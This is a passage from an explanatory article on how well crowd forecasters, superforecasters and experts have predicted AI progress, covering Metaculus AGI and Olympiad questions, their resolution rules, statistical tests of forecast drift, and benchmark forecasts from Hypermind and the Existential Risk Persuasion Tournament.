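The method assumes that questions drop out for reasons unrelated to how soon the event will come. Questions that run out of time don't violate this assumption. But if administrators annul questions about technologies that have gone out of fashion, events will seem to come sooner than they do, because the annulled ones were probably going to happen late or never. A late ruling has the opposite effect, because an event that has occurred is counted as one that hasn't.

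### A gold medal and the rules for awarding it

Metaculus' *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (2022) is a date question that has resolved. It concerns the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students in which about the top 8% win gold. The user qumeric opened it on 13 September 2022, and 41 people made forecasts.

In December 2024 the crowd's median forecast was 7 January 2026, with the middle half of the probability between 17 March 2025 and 16 June 2027. Its last median was 28 November 2025. Metaculus resolved the question as 3 February 2025. AI therefore reached the milestone earlier than the crowd expected, 11 months before the December median and six weeks before the lower quartile.

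A comment on Manifold Markets, a play-money forecasting site, links the ruling to a paper reporting that OpenAI's model o3 had achieved gold on the 2024 contest, in a test its developers ran after the contest was over. Another comment, under the Manifold question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, describes the rules of a Metaculus question on the 2025 informatics contest as allowing this kind of later test on the most recent problems. A rule requiring a medal-level score during a live contest would have ruled out any date before the summer of 2025. Under that rule, the same model could have produced an answer within the middle half of the crowd's forecasts.

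Wording mattered even more on a better-known question about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 of 42 points, enough for gold (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). But neither system was open-source, as Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) required, and the question was still open that November. Its median forecast date had moved later during the year, as had the median on a sister question, Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad* (2024).

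| When Metaculus showed the forecast | Median for an open-source AI | Median for a publicly available language model |
|---|---|---|
| February or March 2025 | 7 April 2026 | 1 December 2025 |
| July 2025 | 21 June 2026 | 10 January 2026 |
| November 2025 | 28 August 2026 | 24 July 2026 |

Someone following only the first of these medians would have seen the date slip by almost five months in the year that AI reached gold. The contest is annual, so when a system fails to qualify under the rules one July, much of the probability moves to the following July.

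The displayed date was also earlier than it should have been. In November 2025, the open-source forecast on the site still had a quarter of its probability before 15 July 2025, although those dates had passed without a resolution. The likely reason is old forecasts, which can stand for nearly eight years on a question this long. If the crowd had moved that expired probability proportionally to future dates, the median would have fallen between late August 2026 and March 2028.

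The LessWrong post *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a wager on similar terms but without the open-source condition. The Metaculus terms quoted in the post also require the system to take the most recent IMO test ("previous years do not qualify"). The closed systems of July 2025 counted for the bettor, which puts the event about nine months before the open-source question's February median.

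DeepSeek's mathematics model came closer to meeting the Metaculus terms. Willison notes that the company released the weights under a permissive licence on 27 November 2025, and that the model had a gold-level score on the 2025 problems, then the latest. If that release counts, the crowd's November median was nine months too late, though the date falls inside the middle half of its forecast. The size of the apparent error on this milestone depends on what "open-source" covers as well as on how fast AI improved.

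## The forecasts for the arrival of general AI

Metaculus's two best-known AI questions are about when general AI will arrive. Neither has resolved, so the forecasts cannot be scored yet. For now, there is only a record of how the crowd's predicted dates have moved, which people often read as evidence that the crowd is too early or too late.

The user Anthony opened the easier question, on "weakly general" AI, on 18 January 2020. The harder question, on the first general AI system, opened that August. Each lists four tests that a single AI system must pass. The wording below comes from a March 2023 copy of Metaculus' *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) for the easier question and from a copy of the Metaculus text on Manifold for the harder one.

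| Kind of test | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test comparable to the one for the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language or knowledge | 90% on a robust set of Winograd problems, which ask what an ambiguous pronoun refers to | An average of 90%, and at least 75% in every subject, on a large multiple-choice test (MMLU) |
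| Mathematics or programming | Match the 75th percentile of students on SAT mathematics, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS benchmark at the first attempt |
| Game or physical task | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions |

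In a Turing test, a judge talks to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. "Adversarial" means the judges deliberately try to expose the machine.

Both questions also require a single "unified" system, so a set of specialised programs joined together for the purpose doesn't count. The system must be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe what it is doing during the game or the assembly.

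### Which tests AI has passed

*When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions* (isinlor, 2020) is a separate Metaculus question on the multiple-choice requirement. Metaculus resolved it as 20 June 2025. The last median from its 91 forecasters was 18 August 2025, about two months after the resolved date.

The exam scores required by the weak question are no longer an obstacle either. A score of 600 was enough for the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics in 2016, and AI systems reached gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. It is harder to verify that a model was trained on no more than ten SAT papers. Training data drawn from much of the web may include far more, and only the model's developer could find out. OpenAI's gold-level result on the 2024 informatics contest suggests that leading models could meet the APPS programming requirement, though the contest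 used different problems.

Blockchain News reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, wrote in February 2026 that leading models had already met several of the weak question's milestones. A trader commenting under Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* had bet against it because of two remaining obstacles, Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system. The game was also the benchmark on which nobody improved the score during the Metaculus prize tournament. The Montezuma's Revenge requirement could stay unmet for years simply because no leading lab wants to spend time on a 1980s video game.

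Passing a conversation test is a matter of degree. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passed a Turing test in Finnish, by a criterion fixed in advance. The researchers had expected Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. The judges did about as well as they would have by guessing, although with 33 decided games their true success rate could be anywhere from about 34% to 69%.

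Metaculus's harder question requires a two-hour conversation in which the judges may also send pictures and sound. In the human games that *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) reuses as test material, 284 people each played eight rounds of only five minutes. A judge could also unmask many commercial chatbots by asking for something that their developers have trained them to refuse. No developer appears to have formally tested a model under these conditions.

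The weak question's conversation test has a different problem, because it refers to the Loebner Prize, which no longer exists. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* argues that this test was the hardest of the four weak requirements because it was the only adversarial one. The paper relies on archived web pages for details of the contest. Five people had made forecasts on Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), which administrators resolved as Ambiguous. For the weak question, somebody will have to decide which other Turing tests are similar enough to count.

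Nobody appears to have tried the model Ferrari task either, but general-purpose models have become much better at controlling robots. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, describes the company's experiments with a four-legged robot. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not do any of the tasks on its own, and people using it as an assistant took 181 minutes to finish them all. In May 2026, Opus 4.7 completed all but one on its own in under ten minutes. It failed to reposition a ball properly, so it is still a long way from being able to fit together the small parts of a model car.

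### How either question could end

A demonstration of all four abilities would resolve the general question, but a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system has these abilities would also be enough, as would a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts whom the author chooses. The weak question has similar rules, except that the three-person vote is only for disputed cases.

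In September 2026, OpenAI came close to making a statement that would test these rules. After the company released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia also said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man defined AGI or gave a test for it, and that researchers had not directly evaluated Astra on some of the abilities they have proposed as signs of general intelligence. Brockman didn't mention Turing tests or model cars, so his remark doesn't meet the rule, though a slightly more specific statement from him might have.

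The resolution date is the day someone first publicly describes the system and its capabilities, even if the ruling comes much later. A committee meeting in 2028 could therefore decide that the first general AI arrived in 2026. This may explain some of the probability that the crowd still places on past dates, though much of it probably comes from old forecasts that nobody has updated.

### The dates since 2020

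The table gives the crowd's median at each date, with the middle half of its probability in brackets where that is available.

| When the forecast was shown | Weakly general AI | First general AI system | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | (not yet open) | The Decoder |
| Spring or summer 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| March to July 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
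| February or March 2025 | 2026 (2025 to 2029) | 4 April 2030 (October 2026 to April 2038) | Metaculus, Metaculus |
| June 2025 | 7 February 2027 (November 2025 to December 2029) | | Metaculus |
| Early September 2025 | 16 April 2027 (January 2026 to May 2030) | | Metaculus |
| Mid-October 2025 | 15 August 2027 (March 2026 to March 2031) | October 2033 | Metaculus |
| End of October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) | Metaculus |
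| February 2026 | | 2033 (lower quartile 2029) | 80,000 Hours |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 (November 2026 to March 2032) | February 2033 (March 2029 to June 2041) | Metaculus |
| Second half of 2026 | 3 September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | 8 November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) | Metaculus |
| November 2026 | | 15 April 2030 | Metaculus |

The first three rows come from an undated article on the AI news site The Decoder, *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. It was probably published after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, because it mentions the model, and no later than 18 July that year, when Lifeboat reposted it. The article describes the 2022 figures only as about a year old. The row for the second half of 2026 must be earlier than the November one, because the general question had 670 comments at that point and 686 in November.

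The early rows also omit some large reversals. Users discussing the weak question in spring 2022 noted that in 2020 its median had been as early as 2032, before rising to 2047 by October 2021 and then falling to 2036.

Between 2022 and 2023, the median forecast date moved about 17 years earlier on the weak question and about 26 years earlier on the general one. Both medians moved later during 2025 and earlier again in the second half of 2026. In November 2026, the general median was within eleven days of its February 2025 date.

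### Why a date can slip when the forecaster is right

Suppose general AI has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year, however long people have already waited. A forecaster who knows this puts the median arrival date about 6.6 years away. If general AI hasn't arrived a year later, the median is still 6.6 years away, so the forecast date has slipped by a year. There is a 35% chance that general AI still won't have arrived after ten years. The forecaster will then look foolish for having predicted it in six or seven years every time, even though each forecast was correct given the odds.

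The average date behaves differently from the median. If each year's arrivals count at the end of the year, the forecaster's average date is ten years away. There is a 90% chance that general AI doesn't arrive in the first year, which moves the average one year later, and a 10% chance that it does, which makes the date nine years earlier than the average. The expected change is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, because the rare large move earlier balances the likely small moves later. Anyone looking at the history of an unresolved question has seen the small moves later but not the large move earlier.

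The yearly chance need not be constant. Write h(t) for the yearly chance at time t if the event hasn't happened yet, and m for the median date. At any moment, the probability of no arrival by m is half the probability of no arrival so far. Differentiating that condition shows that, without any news, the median slips at a rate of

h(today) / h(m)

years per year. A forecaster who thinks that AI will arrive either soon or much later has a higher yearly chance now than at the median, and should expect to slip by more than a year every year.

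The Metaculus crowd's forecasts are of this kind, with a long tail of late dates. In June 2025 the crowd gave weakly general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 20 November 2025, 50% by 7 February 2027 and 75% by 4 December 2029. Drawing straight lines between those points gives about 37% by mid-June 2026. If weakly general AI has not arrived by then, the median of the remaining 63% is the crowd's old 68th percentile, in early 2029. The Metaculus median in June 2026 was 23 June 2028. That was 16 months later than the median a year before, but the passing of time alone would have justified a shift of about two years, so the shift is not evidence that the crowd thought it had been too hopeful.

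The same calculation shows that the forecast on the general question was less stable than it looks. In February 2025 the median was 4 April 2030. Someone who held exactly that forecast and heard no further news would have had a median of late 2033 or 2034 by November 2026. The crowd's median was then 15 April 2030, roughly four years earlier, so the crowd had moved towards expecting faster progress. Old forecasts might explain part of that gap but probably not most of it, since even the lower quartile in the previous snapshot was still in the future.

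Between February and mid-October 2025, the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved three and a half years later. If the crowd had spread its first 25% of probability evenly up to October 2026, the passage of time without general AI arriving would account for about half of that shift. The rest must have come from forecasters changing their minds or from a change in who was forecasting.

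The passage of time without the event can't move a median to an earlier date, so the crowd must have been surprised, or its membership or mood must have changed. If the 2023 dates were closer to the truth than the 2022 ones, the 2022 crowd badly underestimated progress. But that judges one forecast by another, and the 2023 crowd's date has already proved too early. Its median for weakly general AI was January 2026, and the question was still open in the second half of that year. According to a Manifold market's record, the median was at one time 18 October 2025. A calibrated forecaster's median passes without the event half the time, so this is only weak evidence that the 2023 crowd was too optimistic. The 2020 crowd's median for the same event was 2050, which may turn out to be decades too late.

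### A test that doesn't need the answer

A forecast that accounts for everything the forecaster knows should have no predictable drift. If someone gives an event a 30% chance today but expects to give it 40% next month, they should give it 40% today. Mathematicians call a sequence without predictable drift a martingale. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents by checking whether one could predict the direction of an agent's next change of belief from what the agent already knew.

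For a date question, the rule applies to the probability of arrival by a fixed day, not to the median. *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (2021) sets out this construction for outcomes of any kind. The probability that the outcome falls below a chosen threshold is a martingale. The probability of general AI by the end of 2030 should therefore have an expected change of zero, falling a little in each year without general AI and rising sharply on good news.

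A crowd that habitually underestimated progress would break this rule, because its probability that general AI would arrive by any fixed date would tend to rise over time, and an outsider could profit from knowing that. The moves from 2022 to 2023 look like such a rise, but a single large surprise would look the same. Anyone who had bet that the trend would continue would have lost money when it reversed in 2025.

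The economists Augenblick and Rabin developed a related test, based on the size of the changes, in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019). They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in the probability. The uncertainty of a forecast p is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For anyone who updates correctly, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

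The proof is short. Let p₀ be today's probability and p₁ tomorrow's. Because the average of p₁ is p₀, the average of (p₁ − p₀)² is the average of p₁² minus p₀². The expected fall in uncertainty is

p₀ − p₀² − (average of p₁) + (average of p₁²),

and since the average of p₁ cancels p₀, this is the same quantity. Adding up many days gives the result for a whole forecast.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that general AI will arrive by some deadline. The uncertainty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and it will be zero once the answer is known, so the total movement should average 0.09. Now suppose that a report first moves the forecast to either 30% or zero, and the deadline then settles the question.

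| Path of the forecast | Chance of this path | Total squared movement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% → 0% | 66.7% | 0.01 |
| 10% → 30% → 0% | 23.3% | 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 |
| 10% → 30% → 100% | 10% | 0.04 + 0.49 = 0.53 |

The average of the three totals, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 0.09. None of the paths totals 0.09 itself, and on the last one the forecast moves almost six times as much as expected even though the forecaster does everything right.

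A forecaster who overreacts to news produces too much movement. Going from 10% to 40%, back to 10% and then to zero gives a movement of 0.19, about twice the expected amount. Augenblick and Rabin observe that a person who updates correctly will rarely keep making large shifts while remaining uncertain. A forecaster who underreacts will become certain after too little movement.

### Applying it to the general AI date

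The published quartiles allow a rough version of this test. In February 2025, the crowd's median date for general AI was 4 April 2030, which implies a 50% chance of arrival by then. Linear interpolation between the later quartiles puts the chance of arrival by that same date at 33% at the end of October, 32% in June 2026, 44% in the second half of 2026 and just under 50% in November.

The squared changes over the 21 months add up to about 0.047, nearly a fifth of the movement the crowd could expect over the question's whole life. Yet the crowd's uncertainty about whether AI would meet the deadline was 0.25 at both the start and the end of that period.

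This result depends on where the calculation stops. Between February 2025 and June 2026, movement was about 0.029 and uncertainty fell by about 0.032, so the two nearly matched. All of the excess movement came in the following five months, when the probability returned to its starting value. Choosing a threshold and a window because the median returned to its old date also guarantees a result of this kind.

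Noise also inflates the figure. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* notes that random error with variance σ² in reported beliefs adds 2σ² to the measured movement at each step. A random error of 5 percentage points in each snapshot would add 0.02 over the four steps, more than two-fifths of the total. Errors of that size are plausible here because the calculation estimates the probabilities from quartiles and the site gives half the weight to a few dozen recent forecasts.

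The crowd also changes as new forecasters join. The number of forecasters on the weak question rose from about 20 to 747 between early 2020 and the Decoder's article, and had passed 1,600 by June 2025. In spring 2022 it grew by a quarter in a single month, just as the date was moving earlier. If newcomers attracted by exciting news expect earlier dates than the existing forecasters, the median will move even if nobody changes their mind. The martingale rule applies to a single forecaster's updates, so it doesn't rule out this kind of shift.

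Even with perfect data, the history of one question couldn't settle whether the crowd's forecasts move too much. In the simplest case, where a 10% forecast goes straight to zero or 100%, the movement averages 0.09 with a standard deviation of 0.24. If a crowd's forecasts moved twice as much as they should, it would take about 28 independent questions for the excess to reach two standard errors. Metaculus has two questions on general AI, and they aren't independent because their forecasts respond to the same news. Different thresholds on one question aren't independent either, since they all depend on the same arrival date. The test would be more useful on the site's hundreds of resolved questions about AI and other subjects.

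### Do the questions measure general AI?

Critics often argue that these questions cover less than their titles suggest. Each test takes at most a few hours, so a system could pass them all and still be unable to do a job that lasts months. On Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders put a 76% chance on the general question resolving for a system that the market's creator would hesitate to call AGI, though only seven people had traded.

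The rules can also make the date too late. An AI might do most office work and still fail to resolve the general question because it refuses to impersonate a human or because nobody has built it suitable hands. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, an overview by a careers organisation, treats the crowd's date as one of several expert forecasts of AGI, and readers who do the same may not realise how much the date depends on robotics. In October 2025 the median on Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was 10 May 2029, about four years earlier than the median for general AI. The crowds on the two questions differ, but the gap suggests that a requirement other than the Turing test, most likely the model car, made the general AI date later.

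That gap is also some evidence that forecasters read the rules, but the factors that users listed are evidence against it. On the general question in November 2026, these included an AI investment bubble, American regulation, export controls on chips and a war over Taiwan. None of those Metaculus displayed mentioned Turing tests or robots. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) shows that the most popular factor on the weak question in October 2025 was a war over Taiwan. The next was an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna.

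The crowd's other answers are hard to reconcile. On a related question, 41 forecasters expected an AGI system 1.33 years after AI passes the "silver" Turing test. Weakly general AI requires passing a test of that type, and in October 2025 its median date was six years earlier than the median for general AI. The difference between two medians needn't equal the median delay, and some of those 41 forecasts may be old. Still, the two crowds probably had different ideas of AGI in mind.

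The changes in the forecast in late 2026 fit either reading. Between June and November, the median date for general AI moved almost three years earlier, from February 2033 to April 2030. During those months, AI companies announced striking results in mathematics and abstract reasoning, but none in physical assembly. A forecaster who was predicting "AGI" in the ordinary sense would have reacted strongly to these results. A careful reader of the rules might have done so too, reasoning that better AI researchers will soon produce better robots, or that developers who already say they have AGI will be more willing to declare that their system meets the criteria.

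The objection therefore limits what a resolution can prove. If the general question resolves in 2027, the crowd's June 2026 median will have been almost six years too late, even if the deciding event was a committee vote or a lab's decision to buy a model kit. If the question is still open in 2035 because no one has held a two-hour Turing test, the crowd will seem to have overestimated progress. An auditor could reduce the problem by scoring each requirement separately, as isinlor's question did for the multiple-choice test. An error on one requirement would then give definite evidence about what AI could do and when.

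## Benchmark forecasts by paid crowds and superforecasters

Benchmark questions avoid most of the problems with forecasting dates for general AI, because each one is about a single score on a fixed day. Prieto found that the Metaculus crowd underestimated these scores in its prize tournament. Two other groups of forecasters who answered similar questions in 2021 and 2022 also underestimated progress, at least on tests of language models.

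The first group entered a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned it in August 2021 with money from Open Philanthropy, which had also paid for the Metaculus tournament. Entrants forecast the highest score that any AI system would have reached on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025:

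- MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests
- MMLU, the large multiple-choice test that also appears in Metaculus's general AI question
- Something Something v2, which tests whether software can recognise what is happening in a video
- robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, the share of small pictures that software still labels correctly after someone has altered them to fool it

Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, which 60 to 70 people shared over the four years. That comes to about $20 per person for each yearly forecast.

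### Two years of results on Hypermind

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Forecast for June 2023 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 21% (made in 2021) | 69.6% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 72.5% (as of July 2022) | 86.4% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | | |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | | |

The second-year results come from Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, which scored only MATH and MMLU.

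In the first year, AI beat the forecast on three benchmarks and fell short on robustness. The video and robustness results were near the edges of the forecast ranges but still plausible. The MATH and MMLU results were above the crowd's 90% range. If the four questions were independent, a calibrated crowd would see two or more results above its 95th percentile only 1.4% of the time. But MATH and MMLU both measure language models, so one surprise about such models could have caused both misses.

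The MATH result also depended heavily on timing. The record was 6.9% when the contest began and was still about 7% until 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. That day, Google published a paper on Minerva, a model that scored 50.3%. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been a small overestimate instead of the contest's most striking underestimate.

Comparisons with the later targets depend less on a single day. In 2021 the crowd expected MATH scores of 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. AI almost reached the 2025 figure three years early, and by June 2023 the record was nearly 18 percentage points above it.

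Steinhardt, who had commissioned the forecasts from Hypermind, had thought even the crowd's predictions for MATH were surprisingly high. Most people would score below 50% on the benchmark, and at least one person had told its creators that it was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. The crowd's predictions were much too low, but closer to the actual result than Steinhardt's expectations.

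### Was the software to blame?

Hypermind's interface restricted the probability curves forecasters could enter, and on some questions it capped the standard deviation. Such a cap makes ranges too narrow, so a miss looks more surprising than it should. The cap doesn't by itself shift the middle of the forecast, so it can't explain why the MMLU result was ten points higher.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who took part, later estimated how much the interface's limits had mattered. On MMLU, Lifland gave a 40% chance that the result would have fallen inside the 90% range with a freer interface. On MATH, Lifland had not used the widest curve available, and was 90% sure that the result would have been above the 95th percentile of even an unrestricted forecast.

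Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score using a tool without Hypermind's limits. AI's June 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026. These were well-paid specialists, so neither the interface nor a lack of effort is enough to explain the miss on MATH.

### Metaculus on the same benchmarks

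Metaculus did better in the second year. On 17 July 2022, Steinhardt recorded its crowd forecasts for June 2023, along with a personal forecast for each benchmark. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. The Metaculus forecasts were similar but predicted slightly more progress, which made them a little better overall. Steinhardt called both sets well calibrated.

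Hypermind's forecasts for the same date closed on 14 August, so its forecasters had four more weeks of information and could read Steinhardt's published predictions. Their range for MATH was narrower than the Metaculus range and still contained the result. The MMLU result was far above their range. Steinhardt had pointed out in July that their MMLU median of 72.5% looked too low, because combining the strengths of two existing models would give about 74.2%.

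Steinhardt's readers suggested two reasons that have little to do with beliefs about AI. One reader who had taken part recalled that the site plotted the current record next to the forecast, which could have drawn less informed people towards the record. Another asked whether the crowd forecast still included predictions from 2021 that nobody had updated.

Two questions are far too few to establish that Metaculus was unbiased. If a crowd is calibrated, there is a 25% chance that both results land in the middle half of its forecasts. If its forecasts were half a standard deviation too low, roughly the bias implied by a mean percentile of 0.65, that chance would still be about 20%. Both results also depended on GPT-4, which set the MMLU record, while a version of it with extra training set the MATH record. If OpenAI had released GPT-4 a few months later, both scores would probably have been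 lower and Metaculus might have looked too optimistic on both.

The forecasts' good result on MATH also depended on the contest rules. The paper behind the 69.6% score described a technique that added about ten points but used training data the rules did not allow. With it, the score would have been about 80%, probably well above Steinhardt's median, and the MATH forecasts would have looked too low.

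Laboratories' secrecy also makes benchmark results harder to forecast. One person who entered both the Hypermind contest and the 2022 tournament described below skipped the MMLU questions because they had learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Forecasters without such access had to predict both what AI could do and what laboratories would publish by the deadline.

The Metaculus crowd also made its forecasts 17 days after the jump on MATH. They show that the crowd could forecast sensibly after seeing the jump, but not that it would have predicted the jump.

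### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The second set of forecasts comes from a much larger exercise, in which the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts answer 172 questions on threats such as AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change between June and October 2022. It rewarded them for accuracy and for persuading each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

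By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored them. The table gives the probabilities for AI from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long texts.

| Result reached | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
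| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the three benchmarks, participants assigned probabilities to a range of possible scores. The chance of any exact score is close to zero, so 9.3% is most naturally read as the probability superforecasters gave to a MATH score at least as high as the one AI achieved. On that reading, the result was at about the 91st percentile of their forecast. The Olympiad question asked for a year, and superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability to a gold medal by 2025.

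All eight figures are below 50%, so both groups underestimated progress on all four questions. The superforecasters were further off each time. But a result that forecasters gave a 20% or 43.5% chance is not very surprising, and the experts' forecast for QuALITY was almost centred on the outcome.

The superforecasters' first forecasts for MATH were much worse. Early in the tournament, they gave only a 5% chance that the 2024 record would exceed 55%, when Minerva had already scored 50.3% or was about to. Steinhardt thinks the forecasts were low because they missed Minerva, perhaps because they ran out of time. They later raised their forecasts, and at least one participant cited the first year of the Hypermind contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress", but the group's forecasts were still too low.

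In August 2023, before anyone knew the 2024 scores, Steinhardt compared the tournament's forecasts with newer ones from Metaculus. Metaculus gave a 50% chance that the MMLU record would end up above the superforecasters' 95th percentile, so its median was at about that level. The institute's later figure of 7.2% puts the actual result near the superforecasters' 93rd percentile. The Metaculus median was therefore about right, or slightly too high. This is a rough inference, since the two sources may have combined individual forecasts differently, and the Metaculus crowd had information from almost a year after the tournament.

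### Why four questions are less than four tests

Like outcome percentiles, the probabilities in the table would be spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the crowd were calibrated. For n independent questions, the chance that they add up to s or less is sⁿ/n!, as long as s is no more than 1. The superforecasters' four figures add up to 0.389, so the chance is

0.389⁴ / 24 ≈ 0.1%.

The experts' figures add up to 0.985, which gives 3.9%.

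These calculations assume the four questions are independent, but all four depend heavily on the same few language models and the same methods for improving them. A forecaster who didn't expect language models to become good at reasoning would have guessed too low on all four. The table shows how quickly the evidence weakens as the questions overlap more.

| Assumption | Chance for calibrated superforecasters | Chance for calibrated experts |
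|---|---|---|
| Four independent questions | 0.1% | 4% |
| As informative as two independent questions with the same average | 2% | 12% |
| As informative as one question | 10% | 25% |

The Olympiad question is also subject to censoring, since the institute could score it in 2025 only because AI had already won gold. The other three questions were about scores in a fixed year. If those three were independent, the chance is 0.8% for the superforecasters and 12% for the experts.

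There is fairly strong evidence that superforecasters underestimated language models in this period. Their forecasts were too low on every question, often by a lot, as were the Hypermind forecasts on MATH and MMLU the year before. The evidence that experts erred consistently in one direction is weak. Superforecasters and experts were surprised by much the same developments, so neither group's results can show how it would do in a different period of AI progress.

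### Climate technology and simple rules

The same superforecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Their median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the actual amount was 0.01 million tonnes. So their low AI forecasts were not part of a general tendency to underestimate new technology.

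The experts overestimated climate technology by even more. They expected hydrogen at $3.50 per kilogram and 0.60 million tonnes of captured carbon dioxide. On all six questions, the experts forecast faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. The institute's experts came from different fields, so the AI and climate forecasts probably did not all come from the same people. Still, the AI experts' better results may not be due to their knowledge of AI, because specialists who generally expect fast progress in their own field would produce the same pattern.

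Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, which scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The institute found weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no good evidence that it beat the trend.

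According to the institute, the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. But AI benchmark scores were rising quickly in 2022. The MATH record went from 6.9% in August 2021 to 50.3% at the end of June 2022, and the actual figure for June 2023 was 69.6%. Extending a straight line through the first two points gives about 100%, which is 30 points too high, and assuming no change gives 50.3%, which is 19 points too low. The Metaculus median was near the actual figure, much better than either.

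Fitting the trend over a longer period would give a different line, and one benchmark over one year can't show which method is best. But it does show that a rule that works across 38 mixed questions may not work on the few about AI. The comparison still gives people who rely on expert judgment reason for concern, and anyone using a forecast of AI progress should at least check it against the trend.

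### Little room left on these tests

Leading models have since come close to the maximum score on MATH and MMLU, and in 2026 a model from the Chinese company RedNote got a perfect score at the Mathematical Olympiad. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that models often approach the maximum score on leading benchmarks within two years of the benchmarks' release. They also warn that test questions can leak into training data, which would make scores rise more than ability.

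A benchmark's maximum score limits how far a forecast can be too low. When the record on MATH was 7%, a crowd could underestimate a later score by 40 points or more. With the record near 100%, it can be too low by only a few points, however badly it misjudges AI. The tournament also asked for MATH and MMLU scores in 2030, but the answers will add little evidence about forecasters' accuracy, because almost any forecast that allows for a near-perfect score will look reasonable.

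Forecasters have therefore moved to harder tests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for one of them, the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%.

Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. The low benchmark forecasts are only a modest reason to suspect that 1% is too low, because the answer depends on Bostrom's judgment of what counts as AGI as well as on what AI can do.

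## Forecasts made in 2024 and 2025 and scored by late 2026

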